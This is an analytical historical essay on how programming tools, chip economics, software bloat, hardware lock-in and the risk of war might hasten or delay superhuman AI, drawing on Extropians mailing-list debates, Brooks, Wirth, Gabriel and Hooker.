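Goertzel's AI would infer what a change does, whereas the AI in *Goals of Flare* would make the change and test it. Tests can miss errors that a proof would rule out, but proofs are much harder to produce. Both approaches require someone to define what counts as an improvement. That is fairly easy for a sorting routine, which should give the same answers in less time, but nobody had a comparable definition for better thinking.

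Goertzel himself said he disagreed with Yudkowsky about when to use self-modification. He understood Yudkowsky to want it early, as a way to reach the first fairly intelligent AI, but after much thought he had found no good way to do this. If he was right, a language that makes self-modification easy would help little until researchers had built a fairly intelligent AI by other means.

### Which language should an AI programmer use?

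On 27 April 2001 Jerry Mitchell asked the Extropians how someone could help bring about a singularity. He was thinking of learning to program but had found C difficult. His thread, *How to help create a singularity*, ran into May, and much of it was about teaching beginners. Yudkowsky recommended Python or Java and dismissed C. Sandberg suggested Scheme, a small dialect of Lisp, followed by Java. He doubted that the Singularity would happen before Mitchell had learned C, and thought it would take investors, neuroscientists, lawyers and many others besides programmers.

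James Rogers defended C because his company had hired recent graduates who were productive in Java but wrote code for an idealized computer. When a project pushed the hardware to its limits, older programmers had to step in, because the graduates did not know how their software used the machine. Languages like Java save programmers' time partly by hiding the hardware, which is a disadvantage in AI if the program needs all the computing power its developers can afford. Yudkowsky agreed that programmers should know a lower-level language, but preferred C++ to C. Although he had the most experience in C++, he would never use it for a problem he could solve in Python or Java.

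Eugene Leitl, a frequent contributor to the list, recommended using Python and C together. A programmer can write most of a project in Python and use C for the parts that must run fast. This weakens the case for a new language, since programmers could already get much of Python's convenience and C's speed.

Aleks Jakulin argued that existing languages were unfit for AI. He compared building an AI in C or Java to building a castle from gravel with bare hands. He thought programmers needed tools that worked directly with concepts, causes and contexts. He imagined a system that stored knowledge about its code alongside the code and recompiled the most heavily used parts to run faster, much like Flare and the self-optimizing compiler. But a language can't include a command for forming concepts until someone works out how to form them. Jakulin acknowledged that nobody yet knew how new concepts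 should emerge or how a program could estimate the reliability of its knowledge, among other things.

Leitl thought the languages would be easy to fix with a few extensions for operating on many numbers at once, while the hardware would take decades. He thought AI was too complex for people to write explicitly in any language, so they should define what they want the system to do and let it search for the pattern of numbers that does it. Jakulin replied that the question was how much guidance people should build in, and placed himself somewhere between pure evolution and hand-written intelligence. Leitl wanted to use simulated evolution as far as possible, and to let even the division of the system into parts emerge without human design.

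If Leitl was right, a language for expressing a programmer's ideas about thinking would hardly affect when AI arrives, because the programmer would not be supplying those ideas. The date would depend on how much searching a computer could do, and therefore on hardware.

### Brooks's argument

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave the best-known argument against expecting too much from programming tools in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He distinguished "accidental" difficulties, which come from the tools, from "essential" ones, which belong to the problem itself. Keeping track of which memory location holds which number is an accidental difficulty. An essential one is that an airline reservation system must handle thousands of interacting rules about fares, seats and connections, whatever language its programmers use.

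High-level languages had removed many difficulties that were not inherent in programming, and Brooks credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. He did not expect another gain like that, because most of the remaining work was deciding exactly what the program should do. He predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

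If accidental difficulties take up a fraction *a* of the work, a tool that removes them all leaves 1 − *a* of the work, so productivity rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *a*). A tenfold improvement requires *a* to be at least nine-tenths. If *a* is one-half, such a tool only doubles productivity.

The Singularity Institute's own estimate for AI is much less favorable to a new language. In *Goals of Flare*, the institute wrote that nine-tenths of self-improving AI, perhaps 97 percent, is cognitive science and has very little to do with language. If these figures are roughly the shares of the work, even a perfect language could shorten a ten-year project by at most one year, or by less than four months on the higher figure. The institute did argue that language matters most at the beginning, before the AI is intelligent enough to decode machine instructions by itself. Flare could therefore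 be important for getting started, but the cognitive science would still have to be done.

When Yudkowsky wrote of Flare Two that "there is a silver bullet", he apparently had Brooks in mind. He observed that what makes a program coherent exists only in the programmer's head, or at best in documentation for people. If the language could represent each part's purpose, an AI could notice when the code failed to serve that purpose, and might eventually turn a statement of purpose into a program. This would reduce the essential difficulties as well as the accidental ones, so Brooks's limit on better notation does not rule it out. But nearly all of the gain would come from the AI inside Flare Two, which somebody would first have to build without its help, so the programmers of Aicore One would still face the essential difficulties.

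Brooks's argument does not rule out that some programs are so awkward to write in existing languages that nobody attempts them. The institute claimed that Flare would solve problems that could not realistically be solved in any other language. A working Flare program that solved such a problem would have been good evidence.

### What became of Flare

On 16 July 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropians in *PROJ: Flare* that the Flare project still had no funding, but that a programmer in Atlanta might lead it part-time as a volunteer. The interpreter would probably be written first in C++, Perl or Java. Eight days later, Yudkowsky announced the formal launch, with Dmitriy Myshkin as leader, and Myshkin wrote that he hoped Flare would greatly speed up the institute's AI work. The Flare Project eventually listed a team of five, with Yudkowsky responsible for specifications and architecture.

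The Singularity Institute (2001) said on Flare's early home page that it hoped to write the first line of code in late August. It already thought the AI project would probably begin before Flare was ready, in which case its programmers would imitate Flare in Python, at least for the prototype. Flare apparently never became a working language that AI researchers could use, so nobody could measure how much time it saved.

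Samantha Atkins (2001), a programmer on the Extropians list, had objected to the design before the launch. She argued that XML would cripple a system as sophisticated as a superintelligence, because it was designed to exchange data, not to express algorithms. An XML file is a hierarchy, while the relationships in a program often form a network. She said that translating between FlareSpeak and XML would waste computing time whenever the AI examined its own code. Lisp, she argued, already let programs read and generate other programs, and a Lisp programmer could add richer annotations than Flare's.

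In the message she was answering, Yudkowsky had explained that he wanted XML's underlying structure, a tree in which every node can carry additional information, rather than the text with its angle brackets. The text would matter only when someone saved or inspected a program. This answers the complaint that XML is ugly to read, but it also makes XML less important, since a programmer can build an annotated tree in Lisp or most other languages.

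Flare's real advantage would have been a shared standard for annotations. In *Flare vs LISP*, Yudkowsky objected that Perl and Python had no standard for what an annotation means or where to find information about it, so an annotation was useless outside the package that created it. A standard solves that problem only if many programmers follow it. A private team building its own AI could have gotten much of the same benefit by agreeing on a set of rules in Python or Lisp, without a new language.

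The idea still had supporters in 2004, when Mark Waser (2004) told the SL4 mailing list that he wanted an environment in which programs are also data, so that software could generate and alter them automatically. He thought that making a language compatible with XML would almost guarantee this and would let it use many existing tools. He was replying to the objection that a good language may be translatable into XML without XML being what makes it good, and he accepted that point. The Flare documents do little to answer the objection, because they describe many features but contain few programs that would show a programmer why those features belong together. The AI systems that now write software learned largely from ordinary code in languages such as Python and C++, without the annotations that Flare's designers thought an AI would need to get started.

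## How could technical progress delay superhuman AI?

A successful technology can delay AI more than a failed one. A programming language that nobody adopts wastes little more than its designers' time, but chips may become so fast that customers stop paying for faster ones, a popular design may displace one that suits AI better, or an invention may lead to a war. Often, though, AI would have come no sooner without the advance, and is late only compared with a forecast that assumed every trend would continue.

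### When computers are fast enough

In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky worried that Moore's law could end because nobody could pay for the next chip factory. The cost of building one also keeps doubling, a little-known companion to Moore's law, and chip makers can meet that cost only if customers keep buying faster machines. Bill Gates had told Intel that however much power it supplied, he would develop exciting software to bring the machine "to its knees". By 2000, computer performance had grown a thousandfold, and Yudkowsky thought Gates might be failing to keep this promise. The programs that still ran slowly weren't exciting, and people had begun to wonder whether they needed the newest computer.

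AI researchers could not avoid the problem by using supercomputers, because these increasingly consisted of thousands of Pentiums, Intel's ordinary desktop processors. Their price therefore depended on a mass market of office and home users. Yudkowsky wanted to encourage "ultracomputing", software that needs massive computing power and is useful enough to justify the expense.

*The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), by the economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q, offers a way to test this fear. When the price of computing halves, total spending rises if customers buy more than twice as much and falls if they buy less than that. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, *e*. In the simplest model, each halving of the price multiplies total spending by 2^(e − 1). If *e* is 1.2, spending rises by about 15 percent with each halving and quadruples after ten. If *e* is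 0.8, spending falls by about 13 percent with each halving and drops to a quarter of its original level after ten.

Quiggin thought the elasticity, *e*, was a bit greater than one, because information technology had taken a growing share of investment while the part of the economy it mainly drove was still small. Total spending on computing would then keep rising, but perhaps not as fast as the cost of a factory. If the price of computing halves every two years and the cost of a factory doubles every four, *e* would have to be 1.5 for spending to keep pace, unless general economic growth made up the difference.

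Two chip makers that can't each afford a new factory can merge or share one, but this leaves the world dependent on fewer factories. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, argues that advanced chip factories are so expensive and so vulnerable to governments that regulating them worldwide could delay brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer. Progress in manufacturing could therefore make it easier to impose a delay, even as chips keep improving.

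Chip makers might also raise their prices. In the LessWrong discussion *How would you stop Moore's Law*, one participant argued that more than half of customers could and would pay over twice as much for electronics if nothing cheaper were available. But customers can usually keep the computer they already have, and those who think it is fast enough are the least likely to pay double for a new one.

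The best reply to Yudkowsky is that customers kept finding new uses for fast chips. Readers of Quiggin's post pointed to digital photography, phones and cars. Video games mattered most for AI. Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) describes how researchers in the 2000s used graphics processing units (GPUs), chips sold for games and animation, to train neural networks. These are programs that learn by adjusting many numerical settings. Specialized neural-network chips had failed in the 1980s and 1990s partly because they had no consumer market, whereas game players were already paying for GPUs. Yudkowsky was right that AI depended on ordinary customers, but he underestimated how much computing they would want.

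Even if demand had collapsed, fast chips would not have delayed AI compared with slow ones, because researchers would still have had the fast chips, though with no prospect of much faster ones. More efficient software could delay AI, however. If programmers had made every popular program run well on old machines, customers would have had less reason to upgrade, and chip makers would have had less money for the next factory.

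### Software that wastes the gains

In *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995), Niklaus Wirth, the Swiss computer scientist who designed Pascal, complained that programmers were using up whatever memory and speed the chip makers supplied. He quoted two humorous laws, which he credited to Parkinson and Reiser: software expands to fill the available memory, and it gets slower more rapidly than hardware gets faster. He considered such laws too general to prove or refute, but thought they described the situation well. Customers put up with the growth because they had trouble telling essential features from decorative ones, such as icons of antique mailboxes.

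If waste grows at a steady rate, one can calculate how much it delays AI. Suppose hardware doubles in power every *h* years and the computing power a program needs for the same job doubles every *w* years. Useful computing power then grows by 1/h − 1/w doublings a year, so it doesn't grow at all if *h* and *w* are equal. If hardware power doubles every 18 months and the power needed for the same job doubles every three years, useful power doubles every three years. A forecaster who expected ten doublings in 15 years would have to wait 30 years.

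One of Wirth's own examples suggests that waste grew more slowly than hardware improved. *Episode 56* of a programming podcast recounts his frustration that a text editor needed about 8 kilobytes of storage in the 1970s and 800 in the 1990s, with the same capabilities. A hundredfold increase over about twenty years is one doubling every three years. If memory per dollar doubled every 18 months, it grew about ten-thousandfold, so a dollar of memory could still hold a hundred times as many copies of the editor. The example covers only one program, and storage rather than speed, but it fits the first law much better than a literal reading of the second.

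The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier applied the complaint to the Singularity in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), where he described a "reverse Moore's Law" under which software becomes slower and more bloated as processors get faster. He was attacking the belief that hardware growth would improve the quality of computing as well as the quantity. He conceded that this was not entirely fair, since speech recognition and language translation had improved and programmers were learning to run larger databases.

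Those exceptions matter because they are the programs closest to AI. A commenter on Quiggin's post, abb1, thought that almost every doubling went into graphics, portable code and easier programming languages, and hardly any into "intelligence". Another commenter, Paul, pointed out that banks were now using telephone speech systems that researchers had demonstrated about twenty years earlier. The systems would have needed hundreds of megabytes of memory, far too much for ordinary use at the time, but by 2005 a cell phone had enough. Faster hardware had made them practical despite all the bloat.

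An AI laboratory also doesn't have to write its programs the way an office-software company does. Wirth built a system called Oberon to show that programmers could use a fraction of the usual memory and processor power without giving up flexibility or function. If discipline is enough to avoid waste, a laboratory short of computing power has a strong reason to practice it. Wirth's complaint about wasteful software is therefore a poor reason to expect a long delay.

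Better hardware makes bloat possible, but bloat rarely leaves users worse off than before the hardware improved. Even if every new word processor were slower than the last, researchers could run their old programs on the new chip. Bloat may even have helped AI by sustaining demand for faster computers, which Yudkowsky worried about. Gates promised software heavy enough to overwhelm each new machine, and people who bought faster computers to run it paid for chips that AI researchers could use more efficiently.

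### Projects too large to finish

Lean programming would not help if software is unwieldy by nature. Lanier asked whether it is, or whether human error is the only cause. He thought this was the most important question about the future of mankind if there was anything to the predictions of Kurzweil and Moravec. He saw no evidence that hardware was improving fast enough under Moore's law to overcome the problems of software without new intellectual achievements that nobody could foresee.

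Large programs are hard partly because their parts can interfere with one another. A program with 10 parts has 45 pairs that might conflict, and one with 100 parts has 4,950. Yudkowsky wrote that projects above a certain complexity were bogging down even when companies used fairly modern languages. He called these "Slow Zone" problems, apparently after the region of space in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* where advanced intelligence can't exist. He feared that executives who had put trillions of dollars into software would begin to doubt that it paid. He hoped the AI tools he planned for programmers would prevent this problem too.

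Vinge developed this danger into a full scenario in a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* In it, large software projects keep failing, so customers have no use for much more powerful machines. Demand for hardware falls, and Moore's law stops without reaching any physical limit, even though engineers could still design the next chip. In 1993, Vinge had worried that they would be unable to design it.

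In Vinge's scenario, the delay comes from a lack of progress rather than from progress itself, but it is still a serious problem for hardware forecasts. Moravec and Bostrom could assume that if the programs came late, cheap and powerful computers would already exist to run them. If Vinge's scenario is right, the failure of software also stops hardware from improving. A programmer who worked out how to write an AI might have to wait for chip makers to start improving their products again.

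The weak point is the idea that using more powerful hardware requires more complicated programs. Quiggin mentioned weather forecasting, where steady improvements in accuracy need exponentially more computation. A forecaster can divide the atmosphere into smaller cells and run much the same equations many more times. Neural networks are similar, because a program of moderate length can train a small network or an enormous one. By 2020, Hooker described a "bigger is better" race among laboratories to add adjustable settings to their networks. The laboratories had found a use for almost unlimited hardware without first learning to manage huge amounts of hand-written code.

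### When the wrong design wins

Progress most clearly causes delay when a successful design prevents a better one from developing. During the Extropians' discussion of programming languages in April 2001, Leitl called current languages "broken" and said the hardware was too. He described a vicious circle in which each holds back the other, because programmers write for existing chips and manufacturers build chips for existing programs.

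Jakulin agreed, noting that many hardware companies had lost money on products that programmers never supported, so almost nobody would sell a new technology without knowing how customers would use it. Even field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits a user can rearrange after manufacture, had remained niche products because they were too radical. But he thought progress came in small steps, and that solutions would follow once someone demonstrated the need. A programmer could start by simulating a new kind of hardware in software.

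Richard Gabriel, who worked at the Lisp company Lucid, had already explained in *The Rise of Worse is Better* how an inferior design might win. He contrasted two ways to design software. Designers who want "the right thing" insist that a system be correct, consistent and complete, even if this makes it hard to build. "Worse is better" designers put simplicity first, above all for the people who build the system.

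His example was a program that asks the operating system to do something lengthy, such as reading a file, and is interrupted partway through. The right thing is for the operating system to back out and restore the program's state, so the program can carry on as if nothing had happened. This is difficult to implement. Unix sometimes just returned an error code, and the program had to check the code and try again.

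Because Unix and the language C were simple, programmers could quickly move them to new computers, including small, cheap ones. Gabriel estimated that they provided 50 to 80 percent of what people wanted, which was enough for them to spread rapidly. Users learned to expect less, and experts then improved the systems. By 1987 Lisp compilers were about as good as C compilers, but many more experts wanted to work on C. Gabriel warned against concluding that C was the right language for AI. He thought a half-finished solution had to be basically right, and that C was not basically right for AI. Yudkowsky borrowed Gabriel's strategy for the first version of Flare.

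Gabriel later attacked his own argument in *Worse is Better is Worse*, under the pseudonym Bourbaki. He objected that the two kinds of design had never competed directly. Unix ran on the PDP-11, a computer cheap enough to buy with a small research grant, and on its successor, the Vax. The operating systems Gabriel admired ran on the PDP-10, which cost at least five times as much as a Vax. Unix was the best system available on the cheaper machines, and its users would have abandoned it for anything better. If so, C and Unix won because of the price of hardware, and their success is weak evidence that users reject better designs.

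Lisp machines, computers that companies such as Symbolics built to run Lisp, seem to be a clear case of AI losing hardware it needed. The full version of Gabriel's paper, *Lisp: Good News, Bad News, How to Win Big*, recounts how AI promoters raised expectations too high and customers then blamed the Lisp companies. A 1989 *Forbes* article criticized Symbolics for believing that AI would take off and that it needed proprietary hardware.

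But AI programmers could still use Lisp after its special hardware declined. According to Gabriel, Lisp eventually ran faster on almost any ordinary computer than it had on the single-user Lisp machines of the mid-1980s. In three small tests on a standard Sun workstation in 1987, Lisp programs took between 90 and 107 percent as long as the same programs in C. Ordinary chips had improved enough to make the special ones unnecessary. The inflated promises may have done more damage than the hardware's decline, since they turned customers against AI and the companies that supplied it.

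Leitl quoted Gabriel's complaint about this hype to the Extropians in October 2000, during an argument about Singularity dates. Andrew Lias had said the Singularity might come in 2020, in 2520 or the next day, and that nobody knew which factors would "advance or retard the date". Leitl found this too harsh. He thought it would most likely come slightly after 2020, barring a major war or similar disaster, and said he would be surprised if it didn't happen before 2050.

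Hooker gives a better example of entrenchment, in which Lisp is the entrenched technology. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Lisp suited symbolic AI, in which programmers write down knowledge and rules for reasoning about it, but neural networks were awkward to write in Lisp. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the usual method of training neural networks, by the 1960s and reinvented it twice by 1988. In 1989 they first combined it with the layered networks that later worked well on images. Yet most researchers did not accept deep neural networks as promising until about three decades after these methods appeared.

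Hooker blames much of this delay on the ordinary processor, which carries out instructions largely one after another and exchanges data with memory through a narrow channel. A neural network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, which a suitable chip can split into many small calculations and do at the same time. Researchers had argued since the early 1980s that neural networks needed such parallel hardware. The Connection Machine of 1985 was highly parallel, but Hooker says its manufacturer, Thinking Machines, designed it to favor Lisp-style programming. The company went bankrupt after its initial funding from DARPA, the US military research agency, ran out.

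The rapid improvement of ordinary processors discouraged companies from developing other kinds of chips. According to Hooker, a new chip takes two to three years to develop and costs $30 million to $80 million. Suppose ordinary processors double in speed every 18 months and a special chip takes three years to develop. Ordinary processors will be four times as fast when the chip goes on sale as they were when the project began. A special chip sixteen times as fast as the processors available at the start would be only four times as fast as those available at launch. Three years later it would have no advantage, so an investor would do better to wait for the next ordinary processor.

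In this case, progress in ordinary chips could have delayed AI. If they had improved more slowly, parallel chips might have stayed ahead long enough to find customers, and neural networks might have succeeded earlier. The formula for a faster chip also gives a rough limit on the delay. If ordinary hardware doubles in speed every 18 months, it takes about ten years to catch up with a neglected design that is a hundred times as fast for AI. The delay would be longer if researchers gave up on the approach in the meantime and did not return to it as soon as ordinary hardware was fast enough.

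Suitable hardware can make a large difference. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs. But this comparison doesn't show when neural networks would have succeeded if hardware had developed differently. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have worked on other hardware. The networks of the 1980s may have lacked total computing power as well as parallel chips. GPUs also depended on the same manufacturing progress as ordinary processors, so slower progress would have held back both.

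Researchers escaped this lock-in through the video-game chip (GPU), which Hooker calls a "hardware fluke". She worries that the next escape may be harder because manufacturers now design chips specifically for today's neural networks. Her example is the capsule network, an alternative design for computer vision that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It describes the hardware lottery as double-edged because concentrating on ideas that fit existing chips speeds those up and delays others.

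*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before that hardware is widely available, which gives manufacturers a market. Jakulin gave similar advice in 2001. This approach works best for ideas that researchers can test on a small scale, because an idea that shows its value only on a very large machine may never attract the money to build one.

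### A dangerous technology arrives first

Another technology could delay AI by leading to war, even if it didn't compete with AI for money or programmers. Yudkowsky's main example was nanotechnology, which was also the reason for his 2010 deadline. He expected several powerful organizations to develop nanotechnological weapons as fast as they could and use them for blackmail or attack. Even the prospect of such weapons might start a nuclear war. He thought a nuclear war would probably not wipe out humanity, but would set it back "ten or fifty years", after which people would face the same race between AI and nanotechnology again. He suggested storing records of AI research and computer design where they could survive the war, to improve humanity's chances in the second race.

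Such a war would be, in the strictest sense, a delay caused by progress. A war that killed everyone would prevent the Singularity altogether, so he considered keeping some people alive more urgent than saving time. He believed that if any intelligent life survived in the solar system, someone would eventually write an AI.

Yudkowsky also thought nanotechnology could make AI come sooner. Engineers might use it to build computers far more powerful than any silicon chip, and he expected these "nanocomputers" to be among its first applications. He proposed designing a "brute-force" seed AI in advance, which would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching vastly more possibilities, roughly as Deep Blue had done to beat Kasparov. If the design was ready, the Singularity could follow almost as soon as someone built the first nanocomputer. He said he did not know whether brute force could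 reach human intelligence.

Whether nanotechnology delays AI on average depends on how likely war is. If nanocomputers brought AI forward by ten years in peacetime, but a war delayed it by fifty, a one-in-six chance of war would be enough to cancel the gain. If a war delayed AI by only ten years, the chance would have to be one-half. These averages leave out extinction, which can't be expressed as a number of years.

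Yudkowsky's argument is weakest at the step from the invention of nanotechnology to war. He wrote that he found the "descent into chaos" hard to picture, and could not find an account of the stages of nanotechnology's development or what people could do with it at each stage. Without such an account, he could not show that weapons would come before nanocomputers, or that governments would have no time to reach an agreement. He did argue that nanotechnology would lack the features that had made nuclear war unlikely.

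Dan Clemmensen had proposed a more general rule, which the *Plan* adopted as "Clemmensen's Law". He thought existing society was good enough to reach the Singularity, and that moderate changes would hardly affect the date. He expected that any radical change would probably cause upheaval and delay it, even if the new system was more efficient. Yudkowsky concluded that people who wanted the Singularity should not get sidetracked into politics. He also worried that AI itself might cause upheaval before it reached human level. Rapid gains in productivity could put many people out of work, and public opposition could lead to laws that forced the project to move abroad.

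Computing history has at least one large exception to Clemmensen's rule. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s but never built it, partly because he could not get precise enough parts. Hooker recounts that the technology to carry out his ideas emerged only during the Second World War, when codebreakers adapted vacuum tubes from radio and radar for computing. Though an enormous upheaval, the war probably hastened the electronic computer, but it left American and British laboratories standing, whereas a nuclear war might destroy them.

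## Does a single advance matter if something else is the bottleneck?

Many advances in computing may not change the date of the Singularity, because AI developers are waiting for something else. Clemmensen's Law is a similar claim about society as a whole. It holds that moderate changes are unlikely to move the date "by much" and that radical ones tend to delay it.

Yudkowsky did not apply the law to AI research, since he expected AI in about 2020 if nobody intervened and hoped to build it by 2010. In *Paths to the Singularity*, Clemmensen (1996) also believed that some technical work could move the date. He expected the first superhuman intelligence to be a partnership between people and software running across the internet. People would set goals, recognize patterns and make decisions, while computers would store data, calculate and present the results as moving pictures. Existing screens,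 joysticks and microphones were probably good enough, but the software was the hard part. He considered better programming tools the most cost-effective way to bring the Singularity forward.

He preferred the partnership because it needed no breakthrough in AI or neuroscience. People recognized patterns better than programs did, so a person could do that part of the work. If he was right, even a breakthrough in machine pattern recognition might not have changed the date of the Singularity, because developers could already rely on people for it.

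The law is hard to test because it doesn't define a radical change or say how many years count as "much". If people call a change radical only after it has moved the date, no evidence can count against the law. A fair test would define both terms in advance. For example, any ordinary commercial product might count as a moderate change, and more than two years as a large shift. Researchers could then compare laboratories that worked on the same problem with and without the new product. If both groups usually succeeded at about the same time, that would support the law.

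Video-game chips, an ordinary consumer product that helped neural networks succeed, are a weaker counterexample than they seem. In Hooker's account, Google's researchers trained their cat-recognizing network on ordinary processors a year before another team did it with game chips, so the game chips made that result cheaper but didn't make it happen sooner. They may still have hastened later results, because far more researchers could afford to experiment.

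A steady trend in computing power is weaker evidence for the law than it seems. The trend would look the same whether engineers had several interchangeable ways to make each new chip, so that no single invention mattered, or each invention was essential and engineers happened to make enough of them.

### Do faster processors speed up progress itself?

In the Extropians' debate of September 1998, Hanson questioned a claim that would make almost every faster chip important. Vinge had written that people were building devices that could run simulations faster than the brain can. He thought it plausible that the resulting speedup would look almost vertical compared with human progress. Hanson took him to mean that faster processors make progress faster. If so, a faster chip would help a laboratory reach the computing power it needs and also hasten later discoveries, including the ones AI programmers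 are waiting for.

Hanson raised two historical objections. Progress sped up enormously between a hundred thousand years ago and about a century ago, although the processors involved, human brains, ran no faster. Over the following century, computers became much faster, but the rate of progress didn't increase much. The first objection shows that progress can accelerate for other reasons, though faster processors could still help. The second is more damaging because the effect of faster computers should have appeared in the twentieth century.

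Finney doubted that Vinge had such a simple relationship in mind. He suggested that simulations might matter only above some threshold of quality, and that the world's computers might still be too weak to contribute much. He proposed comparing their total power with that of human brains. If trends continued, computers would dominate the combined total within a few decades. If their problem-solving methods were as good as people's, humanity's ability to solve problems might then grow by a factor of thousands or millions.

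A small calculation shows how this answers Hanson. If brains supply 1,000 units of thinking power and computers supply one, making the computers ten times as powerful raises the total by less than 1 percent. Once computers also supply 1,000 units, the same tenfold gain raises the total from 2,000 to 11,000. So faster chips could have contributed little to progress in the twentieth century and still contribute a lot later. But if this defense is right, the twentieth-century record isn't evidence for either side. The defense also assumes that good problem-solving programs exist, so it can't show that faster chips would help if the lack of such programs were the bottleneck.

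Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, thought comparisons with all human thought were misleading, because people use most of their intelligence for things like seeing, talking and surviving office politics. He wanted to compare a chip with the thought an engineer can devote to designing the next chip. By that measure computers were already important, since engineers used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next. Growth had been exponential with this feedback in place, and Sullivan saw no reason for it to become explosive. A forecaster who extends Moore's law and then adds a bonus for the help computers give chip designers counts that help twice, because the trend already includes it.

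Hanson accepted that computers would make a difference but doubted that it would be large enough for Vinge's scenario. Even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its present rate, the economy would double perhaps every two years, and he was not sure this was fast enough. Such growth would still be extraordinary, at 41 percent a year. An economy growing at 3.5 percent a year takes about twenty years to double.

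Finney replied that economic growth might be the wrong measure, because laboratories could produce ideas far faster than society could adopt them. Hanson answered that people had always had more ideas than they could put into practice, and that the rate at which they could absorb change had long limited growth. If he was right, faster processors would add to a supply of ideas that was already too large to use. This is a good argument against sudden economic growth, but it bears less on when AI will arrive, because one laboratory can build an AI without waiting for the rest of society to adopt anything.

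Hanson then examined Yudkowsky's illustration in which computers design better computers and each doubling takes half as long as the last. He pointed out that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time for computer hardware. He said it had not fallen in proportion to the number of hardware researchers either, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

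Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the series as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He expected sharper jumps from nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in intelligence itself. He argued that once technology could make minds more intelligent, the speed of progress would depend on how far progress had already gone. This may be true of machines that surpass human researchers, but it does not address Hanson's evidence about ordinary hardware and researchers.

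### Necessity and substitution

If AI requires both a large enough computer and a finished program, it arrives only when both are ready, so a faster computer won't bring it sooner if the program is unfinished. But if a faster computer can make up for a poor program, or a more efficient program for a slow computer, an advance in either can bring AI sooner.

A laboratory in 2000 might expect to have AI in 2020 whether hardware and software are both necessary or interchangeable. If both are necessary, it might be able to afford the computer in 2012 and finish the program in 2020. If they are interchangeable, it might need twenty doublings, about a millionfold improvement, from any mixture of the two. With computing power doubling every two years and better methods halving the computation needed every two years, the two together provide one doubling a year, which also gives 2020.

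| What happens in 2000 | Both are necessary | One can replace the other |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unexpected | 2020 | 2020 |
| Computers suddenly become four times as powerful | 2020 | 2018 |
| Software research stops for five years | 2025 | mid-2022 |
| Software research stops for good | Never | 2040 |

The fourfold gain in computing power equals two doublings, which would save four years if the laboratory were waiting for hardware alone. If hardware and software can substitute for each other, it saves only two, because by finishing earlier the laboratory also loses two years of software progress.

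When AI requires both hardware and software, the value of an advance in one depends on progress in the other. A programming tool that cuts ten years from the software work would get the program ready in 2010 instead of 2020, but the laboratory would still have to wait until 2012 for an affordable computer, so AI would arrive only eight years early. A faster chip that makes the computer affordable in 2008 would save nothing by itself, because the program still wouldn't be ready until 2020. With both advances, AI would arrive in 2010, ten years early. The chip therefore saves two years if the tool exists and none if it doesn't.

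Routes to the Singularity can also replace one another. John Clark argued on the Extropians list that artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and perhaps quantum computers were separate paths, and "you only need one path to go somewhere". If AI would succeed in 2020 and another route in 2030, a ten-year delay to the other route would change nothing. Even a long delay to AI would postpone the Singularity by at most ten years, because the other route would still succeed in 2030. Vinge observed in the same debate that some routes, such as biotechnology, might depend only indirectly on Moore's law. If so, an end to progress in chips would hardly delay them.

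Between strict necessity and free substitution, one input can partly replace another. Economists often describe this with a formula such as

**R = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

Here R is the rate of progress, C is computing power and L is research labor, all relative to today's levels. If ρ is 1, the two inputs are interchangeable. The further ρ falls below zero, the more R depends on the scarcer input. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a ρ of −0.2. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make AI software progress only about thirty times as fast as today. The formula above, which weights the two inputs equally, gives an exact limit of 2⁵, or 32. Economists have since tried to measure ρ for AI research.

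### How far brute force can replace good design

The *Plan* uses both rules. In its last stage, the seed AI shows signs that it can improve itself to superhuman intelligence but is limited by its hardware. Yudkowsky allowed for three possibilities. The Singularity Institute might already own a powerful enough computer, or it might spend a couple of million dollars to rent one for a few days. If no such computer existed, the programmers would continue their research and try again when a significantly better supercomputer became available. A faster chip would bring the Singularity forward only in the third case.

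For his brute-force seed AI, designed in advance to run on nanocomputers, he assumed instead that computing power can replace much of the intelligence in a program. He called software "scalable" if it keeps getting qualitatively better on better hardware, and his main example was Deep Blue. He believed Deep Blue examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two, and suggested that it was therefore about a billionth as smart. By Moravec's count of 200 million positions a second, it would be a hundred-millionth as smart. Either way, the comparison assumes that speed and intelligence can substitute for each other at a fixed rate.

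The rate in chess itself appears to be much worse. A player has about 35 legal moves on a typical turn, so a program that examines every move needs 35 times as much computing power to look one move further, counting each player's moves separately. With a billion times as much power, it could look just under six moves further. Programs that skip unpromising lines can look roughly twice as far, but each further move still multiplies the work. Computing power can replace a good deal of judgment in a game like chess, where the program can recognize a win. An AI trying to redesign itself has far more possible changes to consider and no comparably clear way to score them.

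Yudkowsky thought evolutionary history made brute force worth trying, presumably because human intelligence evolved without anyone understanding how to build it. But he also required that the brute-force AI already be able to understand which parts of itself needed improving. Programmers would have to supply this ability before the speed of nanocomputers could make up for weaknesses in the AI's design.

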